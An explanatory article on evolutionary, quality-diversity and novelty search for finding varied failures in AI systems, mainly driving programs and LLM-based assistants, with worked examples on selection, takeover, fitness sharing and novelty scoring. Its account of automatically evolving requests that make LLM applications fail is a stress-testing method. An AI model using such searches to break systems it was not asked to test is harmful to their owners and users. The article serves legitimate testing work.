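# Quality-diversity and novelty search for finding varied failures

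## What is an evolutionary search for failures?

Quality-diversity (QD) algorithms and novelty search are evolutionary algorithms, which improve a set of candidate solutions through repeated selection and random variation, modeled on biological evolution. Most evolutionary algorithms search for the single best solution. Novelty search looks for candidates unlike those it has already found, and QD algorithms look for a set of good solutions that differ from one another. When engineers use these methods to test AI systems, the solutions are inputs that make a system fail, and inputs that cause worse failures count as better solutions.

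An evolutionary search for failures runs the system under test (a model, agent or application) on a batch of inputs. It keeps the inputs that came closest to causing harm, makes altered copies of them, and runs the system on the copies. If the method works, later batches come closer to causing harm than earlier ones.

### Why testers search

The more familiar way to test an AI system is to run it on a fixed set of inputs and count the errors. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), who present *STELLAR*, a framework for testing applications built on large language models, identify two weaknesses in this approach: test items may have leaked into the model's training data, in which case a good score partly reflects memory, and users phrase their requests in more ways than any dataset can cover. Testing every combination of prompt features would take too long. Eight features, such as topic,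 style of persuasion and share of misspellings, with five values each give 5⁸, or about 390,000, combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each.

Fixed sets also tend to contain only what their makers expected. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that the designers had defined in advance, typically with prepared prompts. Another 33 search for new instances of risks that people already understand, and most evolutionary testing belongs in this group. The tester still has to define what counts as a failure, but the search can find a way of causing it that nobody had written down.

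There is some evidence that this changes the verdict on a system. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares the safety rankings of 24 models on fixed tests and on newly generated ones, and reports a rank correlation of −0.016, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation does not show which ranking is right. The fixed-test ranking is based on nine tests that turned out to measure two different things, which may explain part of the mismatch.

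Generating inputs at random would also avoid the limits of a fixed set, but mature systems rarely fail. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that random sampling becomes inefficient or even hopeless when failures are rare. The search therefore needs some signal that it is getting closer to a failure.

### What a search needs

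Most of these searches treat the system as a black box, meaning they supply inputs and observe only the outputs. Corso and colleagues apply the term to any system whose internals are unknown or too complex to reason about, so a large neural network can qualify even when the tester has all its weights. A black-box search can find examples of failures, but it cannot prove that there are none.

An evolutionary search for failures needs candidate inputs, a way to vary them, a judge and an evaluation budget. For example, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving program, Autoware Mini, in a simulated emergency in which a pedestrian crosses the road ahead of the car. Each candidate consists of three numbers: the car's target speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian's walking speed. The search varies candidates by changing these numbers within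 set ranges.

The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether an output is a failure and how severe it is. A yes-or-no verdict alone doesn't show the search which passing inputs are close to failing. A car that stops ten centimetres short of a pedestrian and one that stops ten metres short both pass, but a small change to the first scenario is far more likely to produce a crash. The search therefore also needs a graded number. Corso and colleagues write the task as minimising a function *c*(*x*) over inputs *x*, where any input with *c*(*x*) below a threshold ε counts as a failure. For collisions, a common choice of *c*(*x*) is the closest distance between the two vehicles. Evolutionary algorithms usually reverse the sign and maximise the resulting number, called fitness. In failure search, fitness usually measures severity, including how close a harmless run came to failure.

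An inaccurate judge makes every later step of the search unreliable. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) tested driving programs by adding a hostile car to the road. Such a car can always cause a crash by swerving in from very close, which reveals nothing about the program under test. The judge therefore rejects any collision in which the hostile car began its manoeuvre from less than a safe distance. It gives valid collisions a 30-point bonus and penalises invalid ones. For language applications, the judge is often another language model, as in STELLAR, and can itself be wrong.

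The evaluation budget is the number of times the search may run the system under test, and it can be very small. Sorokin and colleagues used a detailed physics simulator and ran only 60 to 380 tests in a search lasting two and a half to six hours. Humeniuk and colleagues used a simple two-dimensional simulator and allowed 4,000 tests. Finding twice as many failures with ten times the budget is little evidence that a method is better, so careful comparisons give each method the same budget.

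### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm, the best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm, works in rounds called generations. For example, one application in the STELLAR experiments is an in-car assistant that recommends places to visit. The search holds a population of 20 requests and stores each one as a row of 13 features, such as the type of venue, the cuisine, the minimum rating and the tone of voice.

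The search first evaluates each row. A language model turns the row into a request, such as "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". The assistant answers, and the judge scores the answer. A request gets a high fitness if it leads the assistant to recommend a Chinese restaurant or a restaurant that does not exist.

The algorithm then selects which requests become parents. STELLAR uses tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random, takes the fittest as a parent, and repeats until there are enough parents. A common alternative is roulette-wheel selection, which gives candidate *i* a probability of *f*ᵢ / Σ*f*ⱼ, its fitness divided by the total fitness of the population. A candidate with fitness 0.6 is then twice as likely to become a parent as one with fitness 0.3. Under both methods, weak candidates can still become parents, but their chance falls with their fitness.

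Recombination, or crossover, mixes two parents. For example, if a request for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a request for a German bar rated 5 swap cuisines, the children are a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5. Each parent may pass on some of the features that contributed to the assistant's poor performance. Mutation then changes individual features at random, so an Italian restaurant might become a French bakery. In STELLAR's navigation tests, each of the 13 features has a 7% chance of mutating, which changes about one feature per child on average.

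The last step is replacement. The algorithm evaluates the children, which takes another 20 runs of the assistant, and selects which candidates survive into the next generation, favoring the fitter ones. The loop then starts again. With 1,000 tests per search and 20 per generation, the search can run for about 50 generations.

This loop doesn't require any understanding of why the assistant fails. Variation produces new candidates, and selection directs the search by choosing among them. Sorokin and colleagues report that, in their case studies, STELLAR exposed on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods, and up to 4.3 times as many.

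### The input and what it causes

Crossover and mutation act on the encoding of an input, the row of features or numbers that the algorithm stores, but the tester cares about the behaviour that the input causes. Biologists make the same distinction between genotype and phenotype, and *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which introduced the MAP-Elites algorithm, uses both terms. It also points out that a search can only move among encodings and cannot select a behaviour directly.

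In *Dynasto*, the encoding is a list of 11 numbers between 0 and 1. Ten set the starting position, lane, heading, speed and target lane of the two cars, and the last picks a recorded sequence of actions for the hostile car. The behaviour is what happens in the simulation, such as the hostile car cutting in and braking in the same lane, and the car under test hitting it. Humeniuk and colleagues record this separately as a sequence of events, which nobody could work out from the 11 numbers without running the simulation.

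Varied inputs do not guarantee varied failures, because two very different encodings can lead to the same crash. Varied failures do not guarantee varied inputs either, since a small change to an encoding can turn a near miss into a crash. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) observes that well-spread behaviours correspond to well-spread encodings only when the mapping between them is linear, and there is no reason to expect a linear mapping with a driving simulator or a language model.

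### Failures and failure classes

A failure is a single event in which an input makes the system do something wrong. A failure class is a group of failures that count as the same kind under a stated definition. Software testers have a fairly precise definition. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), two crashing inputs reveal the same bug if one minimal repair stops both crashes.

That paper also shows how much the two counts can differ. It studies fuzzing, which means feeding a program many mutated inputs and watching for crashes. The researchers collected 57,142 crashing inputs for a small programming tool, all of which the fuzzer had counted as unique, and ran each one on 812 successive versions of the tool to see which change stopped the crash. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs. One bug caused 31,103 of the crashes and another caused only 2, and no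 single run found all nine bugs. Fixing only the most frequent bug would have removed more than half of the crashing inputs and left eight bugs in place. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes the same inflation in tests of firmware, the software built into devices.

Driving tests show the pattern on a smaller scale. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped roughly 200 distinct failures per driving program into about 12 patterns. In *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran their own method and an older genetic search, AV-Fuzzer, on the driving system Baidu Apollo, with 1,600 search steps per run. AV-Fuzzer averaged 302 collisions, which fell into 5 types, while the new method averaged 310, which fell into 11. With only three runs per method, the exact figures are uncertain, but such a large difference in the number of types is unlikely to be due to chance.

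Relying more on fitness to guide the search doesn't always find more classes of failure, either. When Humeniuk and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm in their second stage with random sampling, they found fewer failures, but the number of patterns did not drop by a statistically significant amount. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) likewise found that searching only for failures found more of them but covered a narrower range of types.

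The number of classes is usually the more useful figure for a tester who wants to repair the system, but it is also harder to determine. A neural network has no faulty line of code to patch, so the definition by repair applies only loosely, and researchers disagree about what should replace it.

### Eight scenarios

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A tester runs a driver-assistance program in a simulator on eight scenarios. The judge gives each scenario a severity from 0 to 1 and counts 0.5 or more as a failure. The simulator also records the car's speed when it was closest to the other road user (0 for standstill, 1 for the highest speed in the test) and the direction that road user came from (0 for straight ahead, 1 for directly from the side).

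| Scenario | What happens | Severity | Speed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car runs into the back of a braking lorry (crash type A) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Car hits a cyclist crossing the road (crash type B) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Car hits a cyclist who sets off slightly later (crash type B) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Car brakes in time behind a lorry | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Car stops behind a queue | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
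| 6 | Car follows a tractor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | Car passes a pedestrian waiting at the kerb | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | Car passes a van waiting in a side road | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

This example has three failures in two failure classes. Speed and direction form the descriptor, the features a search uses to determine whether two candidates differ in kind. The descriptor doesn't include severity or the labels A and B, because a person or a clustering program assigns crash types after the search. Speed and direction separate the two types well here, but if a tester had chosen weather and time of day instead, the search might have grouped the lorry and the cyclists together.

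A cell is a region of the descriptor space, and the search treats all candidates in the same cell as one kind. Cutting both scales at 0.5 gives four cells. Scenarios 1 and 4 share the cell for fast approaches from ahead, so a serious crash and a harmless stop count as the same kind. Scenarios 2, 3 and 7 are in the cell for slow approaches from the side, scenarios 5 and 6 are in the cell for slow approaches from ahead, and scenario 8 is alone in the cell for fast approaches from the side.

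An archive is the store of candidates that a search keeps for their variety. A candidate's place in it depends at least partly on its descriptor. In the population of a plain genetic algorithm, by contrast, fitter candidates can displace a candidate regardless of its kind. An archive with one place per cell could hold at most four of these eight scenarios, and could never hold scenarios 2 and 3 together. Some papers, including *SimFusion*, also use "archive" for a log of every test the search has run.

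## Why does ranking by severity keep returning the same failure?

A fitness-only search chooses survivors and parents by fitness alone. Its simplest version, truncation selection, keeps the most severe candidates and discards the rest. Suppose a tester applies it to the eight driving scenarios, keeping the top four in each generation and copying each once. The lorry crash (type A) has a severity of 0.9, both cyclist crashes (type B) have 0.7, and no harmless scenario is above 0.3.

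| Generation | Type A | Type B | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first top four are the lorry crash, the two cyclist crashes and the car that brakes in time behind a lorry. Copying them gives four cyclist crashes, so after one generation cyclist crashes look like the more successful class. After two generations, four lorry crashes fill the top four places and the cyclist crashes drop out. After three, the search has lost a real failure class and its population is eight copies of one lorry crash.

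Truncation selection keeps the highest-scoring failures, however small their lead in severity. If the cyclist crashes had a severity of 0.89, they would disappear just as quickly. Even if the judge could not reliably distinguish 0.89 from 0.90, its scores would still determine which type of crash survives.

The example assumes that copies keep their type. In a real search, mutation alters them, which slows the loss but often doesn't prevent it. Some altered lorry crashes will fall below 0.7, and cyclist crashes can take their places for a while. A lorry crash could also mutate into a cyclist crash, but that may require several features to change together. At the 7% mutation rate in Sorokin and colleagues' navigation tests, three particular features all change in only about one child in 2,900, and they must also change to the right values.

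Some searches ask a language model to rewrite candidates instead of changing features at random. These rewrites may add less variety than they appear to. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), which studies searches that evolve computer programs, notes a recurring observation that language models push the programs they mutate towards particular structures. If the same is true of prompts, a population of prompts could become less varied even before selection begins.

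### Takeover and drift

Takeover time is the number of generations that selection alone needs to fill a population with copies of its best candidate. For a search that keeps the best μ candidates out of λ, the course slides *Evolutionary Computing* give the takeover time as ln λ / ln(λ/μ). With λ = 8 and μ = 4, this is three generations.

Other selection rules let the best candidate take over the population more slowly, but most are still fast. Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* derives a takeover time of roughly (ln *n* + ln ln *n*) / ln *s* generations for a population of *n* and tournaments of *s* candidates. For 20 candidates and tournaments of two, that is about six generations, whereas a search with STELLAR's budget runs for about 50. With 2,000 candidates, takeover still takes only about 14 generations, and each generation requires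 2,000 tests.

Roulette-wheel selection is slower because it takes the size of the fitness gap into account. After *t* generations, the expected share of each class is proportional to its starting share multiplied by *f*ᵗ, where *f* is its fitness. The ratio of lorry crashes to cyclist crashes therefore grows by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, per generation. If there are one lorry crash and two cyclist crashes at the start, the cyclist crashes fall to one scenario in eight after ten or eleven generations.

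A class can also disappear when it is just as severe as the others. Suppose a population of eight contains one cyclist crash and seven equally severe lorry crashes, and the search draws eight parents at random. The chance that it never draws the cyclist crash is (7/8)⁸, or 34%. This chance loss is called random drift, or genetic drift. Hutter and Legg (2006), in *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, point out that without enough mutation a population eventually converges on a single genome, even without selection pressure. Goldberg and Deb warn that the effect is strong and easy to underestimate.

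Mathematical proofs show how takeover removes an equally good solution. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) surveys results on a test problem called TwoMax. Each candidate is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and its fitness is the number of zeros or the number of ones, whichever is larger. The two best strings, all zeros and all ones, are equally fit and as far apart as possible. A plain evolutionary algorithm with a fairly small population almost always ends up with only one of them. Once it reaches all zeros, for example, copies of that string replace the candidates that were still approaching all ones. To reach all ones from there, mutation would have to flip every digit at once, which for a string of 30 digits has a probability of less than 1 in 10⁴⁴ per child. If two failures are equally severe, a search may likewise return only the one it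 reaches first.

### Deceptive objectives

Takeover removes failures that the search has already found, but a deceptive objective can keep the search from finding them at all. "Deceptive" here means that following the objective's gradient leads away from the goal.

Suppose a tester is looking for a collision with a cyclist and measures severity by the closest distance between car and cyclist. The search reduces this distance from five metres to one by moving the cyclist closer to the car's path, but the cyclist is in plain view and the car always brakes. The collision happens when the cyclist rides out from behind a parked van. Early scenarios with the van place the cyclist further away and score worse, so the search discards them before it can adjust the timing. The best-known experiments on this problem, called deception, use a robot in a maze, where moving closer to the exit can lead into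 a dead end.

Weaker selection would keep the van scenarios longer, but it would also slow all other progress. More mutation has a drawback too, since Hutter and Legg note that very high rates turn the algorithm into an inefficient random search. A better fitness function, such as one that rewards blocking the car's view, would help more, but to write one, the tester would already have to suspect what causes the failure.

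### Restarts

The most obvious remedy for a search that keeps returning one failure is to rerun it from different starting populations and pool the results. This works well if every failure class is easy to reach. For example, if each run is equally likely to end in either of two classes, ten runs find both with probability 1 − 2⁻⁹, or 99.8%.

Rare classes of failure are much harder to find. If each run reaches a class with probability 0.02, then 50 independent runs miss it with probability 0.98⁵⁰, which is about 36%. It takes 149 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, and most of those runs will rediscover the common failures.

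The runs also have to share the evaluation budget. With the 4,000 tests that Humeniuk and colleagues allowed, 50 runs would get 80 tests each, enough for four generations of 20. Such short runs may well reach the rare class less than 2% of the time. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Parameter-less Compact Genetic Algorithm* (Zheng, 2020) describes a method that saves time by abandoning runs that are probably stuck because of drift. Stopping unpromising runs early saves some tests, but it doesn't direct the next run towards a different failure.

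### Fitness sharing and crowding

Fitness sharing reduces the fitness of candidates that have many similar neighbours. The search divides the fitness *f*(*x*) of a candidate by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) / Σ_*y* sh(*x*, *y*), where sh(*x*, *y*) = max{0, 1 − (*d*(*x*, *y*)/σ)^α}

The sum runs over the whole population, including *x* itself. The distance between two candidates is *d*, and candidates further apart than the sharing distance σ do not affect each other. The exponent α sets how quickly the effect fades with distance, and its standard value is 1.

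In the driving example, four identical lorry crashes with a severity of 0.9 each have a shared fitness of 0.9/4 = 0.225. A lone cyclist crash with no neighbours within σ keeps its full 0.7 and now ranks first. If we ignore harmless scenarios and treat all cyclist crashes as identical, selection favours neither class when their shared fitness is equal. In a population of eight, that means four or five lorry crashes and three or four cyclist crashes.

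The result depends heavily on σ. Suppose the tester measures distance by speed and direction and sets σ to 0.5. The scenario in which the car brakes in time behind a lorry is 0.1 away from the original lorry crash, so this harmless scenario alone cuts the crash's shared fitness from 0.9 to 0.5. In the proofs that fitness sharing works on TwoMax, σ is half the length of the string, the smallest value that separates the two peaks. A tester who doesn't yet know the failure classes can't choose σ this way.

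Sharing can also overcorrect. Six copies of the lorry crash get 0.15 each, less than an isolated harmless scenario with a severity of 0.2. Sudholt describes how a cluster that produces too many offspring in one generation can die out, even when it contains the best solution.

Crowding changes which candidates a new one can replace. In deterministic crowding, a child competes only with its own parent and replaces it if the child is at least as fit. A new lorry crash therefore cannot replace an unrelated cyclist crash. A related method, clearing, lets the best candidate in each neighbourhood keep its fitness and sets the fitness of the others to zero, although some versions let several candidates keep theirs.

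*Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2022) collects the proofs for these methods on TwoMax, all for algorithms that use mutation without crossover.

| Method | Does it find both peaks in reasonable time? |
|---|---|
| No protection for variety | Almost never with a fairly small population |
| No identical strings allowed | Almost never with a fairly small population |
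| No equal fitness values allowed | Almost never |
| Deterministic crowding | 99.8% of the time with 10 candidates |
| Probabilistic crowding, where the less fit candidate can win | Almost never |
| Fitness sharing | Yes, with at least 3 candidates |
| Clearing | Yes, with a large enough population |

Small changes to a rule can make it ineffective. Probabilistic crowding gives the weaker candidate such a high chance of surviving that the search does little better than random sampling. In restricted tournament selection, a child competes with the most similar of several randomly chosen candidates. If the search draws too few, even the most similar candidate may be unlike the child, and the population can still converge on one peak.

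TwoMax also makes deterministic crowding look better than it is, because both peaks are equally easy to reach. Without crossover, a population of ten under this rule amounts to ten separate searches sharing one budget. If each has a 2% chance of reaching a rare failure, the population finds it only 18% of the time. Crowding preserves a failure class once the search has found it, but otherwise has the same weakness as restarts.

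### Speciation and islands

Speciation groups similar candidates into species and makes them compete mainly within their own group. NEAT, a 2002 algorithm that evolves both the structure and the connection strengths of neural networks, popularized the idea. A network with a new structure often performs badly until the search has adjusted its connections, and speciation gives it time to improve before it competes with established designs. Researchers have since tried speciation in populations of prompts. Like fitness sharing, it requires choosing how similar two candidates must be to belong to the same group.

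An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. For example, *MadEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to evolve trading programs, has five islands in a ring, and each island passes 10% of its best programs to its neighbour every five generations. At that rate, a very successful program could reach all five islands within 20 generations.

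Islands are good at spreading a useful discovery. Sudholt describes an artificial problem in which the search must repeatedly choose between two options that look equally good at first, but one leads to a dead end. With ten such choices, a single run gets them all right about once in 1,024 attempts. Independent runs and one large population both typically need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Islands can solve it quickly because those that chose correctly overwrite those that got stuck.

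Migration can hurt a tester who wants to keep several failure classes, since the overwritten islands may contain the only examples of another failure. Migrating less often preserves more variety, but without any migration the islands are just independent runs. This may be why *MadEvolve* and *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for retrieving documents, use both islands and an archive of programs that differ from one another. *RankEvolve* explains the archive by saying that always mutating the best candidate would quickly stall the search.

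### Different encodings, same failure

Sharing, crowding and speciation all need a measure of similarity. The easiest one to compute compares encodings, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose a request to an in-car assistant has 13 features with five possible values each, and only three of them affect a particular failure. The other ten can vary freely, which gives 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, encodings of the same failure. Two of these encodings chosen at random differ in eight features on average, so a search that rewards distance between encodings would score them as very different and could fill its population with versions of the same failure.

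This is why a ban on identical strings fails on TwoMax. After the search reaches the all-zeros string, its population fills up with strings that have a single 1 in different places. The ban allows them because no two are identical, but they all belong to the same peak.

Hutter and Legg propose a search method that avoids measuring similarity between encodings. It picks a fitness level at random and then selects a candidate at that level, so the fittest candidates cannot take over the population. When fitness is severity, however, the method treats a lorry crash and an equally severe cyclist crash as the same kind of failure, because severity doesn't capture how they differ.

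Researchers who evolve robot controllers ran into the same problem. *Sustaining behavioral diversity in NEAT* (2010) reports that grouping networks by their encoding or structure does not reliably keep their behaviour varied. *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* examines rewarding differences in what the robots do instead, which also avoids calculating distances between network structures. A tester who uses this approach still has to choose which aspects of behaviour to compare.

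### The case for fitness-only search

Takeover helps a tester who wants one worst case and has a smooth landscape, meaning that small changes to an input cause small changes in severity and lead steadily towards a single peak. For example, a tester might want the combination of car speed and pedestrian timing that leaves the smallest gap between car and pedestrian at a crossing. If the gap changes gradually with both numbers, tests close to the current worst case are the most informative. Using half the budget on a different kind of near miss would only delay the answer.

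Protecting variety can measurably worsen results on problems with a single peak. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016) compares a basic evolutionary algorithm with six ways of maintaining variety. Only clearing, crowding and fitness sharing found both peaks of TwoMax, but these three did worse on a problem with a single peak. The island model lost variety at every migration and did not find both TwoMax peaks.

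A tester can also use fitness-only search to find several failures one after another. Once engineers have fixed the lorry crash, the cyclist crash has the highest severity, and a new search should move towards it. This is reasonable when repairs are quick and don't disturb the rest of the system. It is less attractive for a large neural network, because each repair may require more training and could introduce new failures. The engineers might also have chosen a different repair if they had known about both crashes from the start.

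## How does searching for novelty alone work, and what does it miss?

Fitness sharing, crowding and islands slow the takeover by the fittest candidates, but fitness still guides the search. Novelty search, proposed in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008), ignores fitness and chooses parents only by how much their behaviour differs from what the search has already found. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives a fuller account and reports more experiments.

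The argument for novelty search is that fitness often fails to reward stepping stones, candidates that have valuable descendants even if they are not valuable themselves. For example, a two-legged robot scored on distance can do fairly well at first by falling as far forward as possible. A robot that starts to swing its legs may fall sooner and score worse, even though doing so is a step towards walking. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling. Once the search has tried most of them, a robot has to stay upright to do something new.

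The same approach could help a tester find the collision with a cyclist who rides out from behind a parked van. Novelty search can keep the early van scenarios that fitness-only search discards, but only if the descriptor includes a feature that distinguishes them, such as how long the cyclist is visible to the car.

### One generation of novelty search

Novelty search can use the same loop as a genetic algorithm with a different score. The search runs the system under test on each candidate and records its descriptor. It then computes the novelty score, the average distance from the candidate to its *k* nearest neighbours in descriptor space:

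ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ dist(*x*, μᵢ), with *i* running from 1 to *k*

Here μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest neighbour of *x*, which can come from the current population or from the archive of past candidates. The highest-scoring candidates become parents, and crossover and mutation work as before.

The search also adds some candidates to the archive. In the 2008 experiments, a candidate entered if its novelty score was above a threshold. The program lowered the threshold by 5% after 2,500 tests without a new entry, and raised it by 20% if more than four candidates entered within that many tests. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler rule that adds either the most novel children or a random sample of them.

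Suppose the descriptor is a single number, the car's speed at the closest approach, and the search has stored behaviours at 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.80. With *k* = 2, a new candidate at 0.13 has its nearest neighbours at 0.12 and 0.15, so it scores (0.01 + 0.02)/2 = 0.015. A candidate at 0.50 has neighbours at 0.80 and 0.15, so it scores (0.30 + 0.35)/2 = 0.325. The search ranks the candidate at 0.50 higher, even if it is a harmless drive and the one at 0.13 is a crash.

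A candidate's novelty score falls as the search stores similar behaviours. A candidate at 0.52 would also score 0.325 before the search stores the behaviour at 0.50, but only 0.15 afterwards. This keeps the search moving to new regions.

The choice of *k* can change the ranking, as a third candidate at 0.79 shows:

| Candidate | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.183 |
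| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.358 |
| 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.503 |

The candidate at 0.79 is almost identical to the stored one at 0.80. With *k* = 1 it gets a very low score, but with *k* = 2 it ties with the candidate at 0.50, and with *k* = 4 it wins. With a large *k*, the search also compares it with distant candidates, which hides the near-duplicate. Lehman and Stanley used *k* = 15 and found that moderate changes made little difference. But their runs had up to 250,000 tests, and *k* probably matters more in a simulator that allows only a few hundred.

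### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots that had to find their way through a medium or a hard maze within 400 time steps. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles, four for the direction of the goal, and a neural network, evolved with NEAT, that steered it. The medium maze had dead ends that led close to the goal, while the hard maze required a robot to move well away from the goal before it could reach it.

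The researchers compared three ways of choosing parents. Fitness-only search rewarded robots that finished close to the goal. Novelty search used the robot's final position as the descriptor, so it rewarded robots that finished where no others had. The third method assigned scores at random. Everything else was the same, and each method had 40 runs per maze.

| Parents chosen by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
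|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 tests on average, compared with 56,334 for fitness-only search. In the hard maze, fitness scores were no more useful than random ones. The 2011 paper gives the success count for fitness as 3 in one place and 4 in another, but the conclusion is the same either way. NEAT already includes speciation and fitness sharing, which protect variety in the networks' structure, but they weren't enough to overcome the deceptive objective.

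Other researchers have found the same ranking, though not always the same success rate. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the mazes and gave each method 50 runs. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 23 runs and an even harder one in 14, while fitness-only search never solved either. This wasn't an exact replication, because it used a simpler neural network instead of NEAT, different sensors and a longer time limit. But the drop in novelty search's success rate on the hard maze, from 98% to 46%, suggests that the method depends a lot on the algorithm around it.

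Herel and colleagues also introduced Sugar Search, which scatters rewards around the maze and gives each one only to the first robot that reaches it. It solved the hard maze 35 times without calculating distances between behaviours. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, compared methods in four hand-designed mazes and 60 generated ones. Novelty search again beat fitness-only search, and so did their own method, which rewards behaviour that departs from recent trends.

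Mazes are a favourable test for novelty search because researchers built many of them to be deceptive, and because the final position is a very good descriptor when the task is to reach a particular place. Lehman and Stanley's walking robots are a somewhat harder test. Novelty search still did better than fitness-only search, but its advantage was much smaller than in the hard maze. Over 50 runs, its robots walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-only search.

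### Even sampling of behaviour

To explain these results, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx argue on theoretical grounds in *Novelty search* (2019) that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random search in descriptor space, so regions of equal size receive about the same number of candidates. Candidates in crowded regions get low scores, so parents tend to come from sparse regions. Their children often behave similarly and fill in those regions.

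If 99% of random driving scenarios end with the car stopping well clear of everyone, random testing uses 99% of its tests on that outcome. Novelty search would use a much smaller share, provided that these scenarios all have similar descriptors.

Sampling evenly also makes the maze results less surprising, because if robots finish all over the maze, sooner or later one will finish near the goal. This works because the walls limit where a robot can go. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could reach new positions by driving into the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Fitness-only search solved it in 2, so when novelty search fails, fitness-only search won't necessarily succeed.

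The theory describes the long run, and a short search can still cover the possible behaviours very unevenly. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, demonstrate this with an artificial problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. Two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the spiral. For each combination of distance measure and mutation rule, they ran 20 searches of 1,000 generations without an archive. The searches covered the whole spiral only when they measured distance along it and mutation was equally likely to move in either direction. With straight-line distances and mutations biased outwards, the searches got stuck near the outer edge.

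A large archive solved this problem because it made the outer turns less novel and eventually pushed the search back towards the centre. Archives of up to 200 candidates were too small, and the search succeeded reliably only with more than 1,000. But in the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 candidates and the search succeeded in all 40 runs. The archive size needed therefore depends on the problem, and a tester limited to 380 simulator runs could not fill an archive of 1,000.

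### Rare failures among many passes

A tester who samples behaviour evenly finds failures in proportion to the share of descriptor space they occupy. If failures occupy 1% of the space, 4,000 evenly spread tests will find about 40. Random inputs may find far fewer. If only one random input in 10,000 causes a failure, 4,000 of them would find 0.4 failures on average. Sampling behaviour evenly has no advantage if failures are as rare among behaviours as among inputs.

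The eight driving scenarios show what happens when the search ignores severity. These are their novelty scores for *k* = 2, using speed and direction as the descriptor and comparing each scenario with the other seven:

| Scenario | Novelty score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 8: passes a waiting van | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 5: stops behind a queue | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| 1: hits a lorry | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 6: follows a tractor | 0.33 | 0.2 |
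| 4: brakes behind a lorry | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 7: passes a pedestrian | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 3: hits a cyclist, later start | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| 2: hits a cyclist | 0.12 | 0.7 |

If the search keeps the top four, its population contains three harmless scenarios and one crash. Both cyclist crashes disappear in the first generation because they resemble each other and the scenario with the pedestrian. They lasted until the third generation under the fitness-only search in the earlier example. The archive might not keep them either, so a tester should log every failure separately.

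Even with a log, nothing directs the search to explore further around a failure. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) points out that novelty search cannot exploit the rewards it finds. If it finds a low-speed collision, it won't look for a more serious one unless the behavior is also different. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find approximate solutions and then improving the best ones with an ordinary fitness-based search, which a tester could also do with failures.

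Ignoring severity is less of a drawback when the judge returns only pass or fail. Fitness-only search then has no signal to guide it until it finds its first failure, while novelty search can still distinguish one pass from another. In *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search*, Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022) name stress testing of autonomous vehicles as a problem where nearly every outcome earns no reward.

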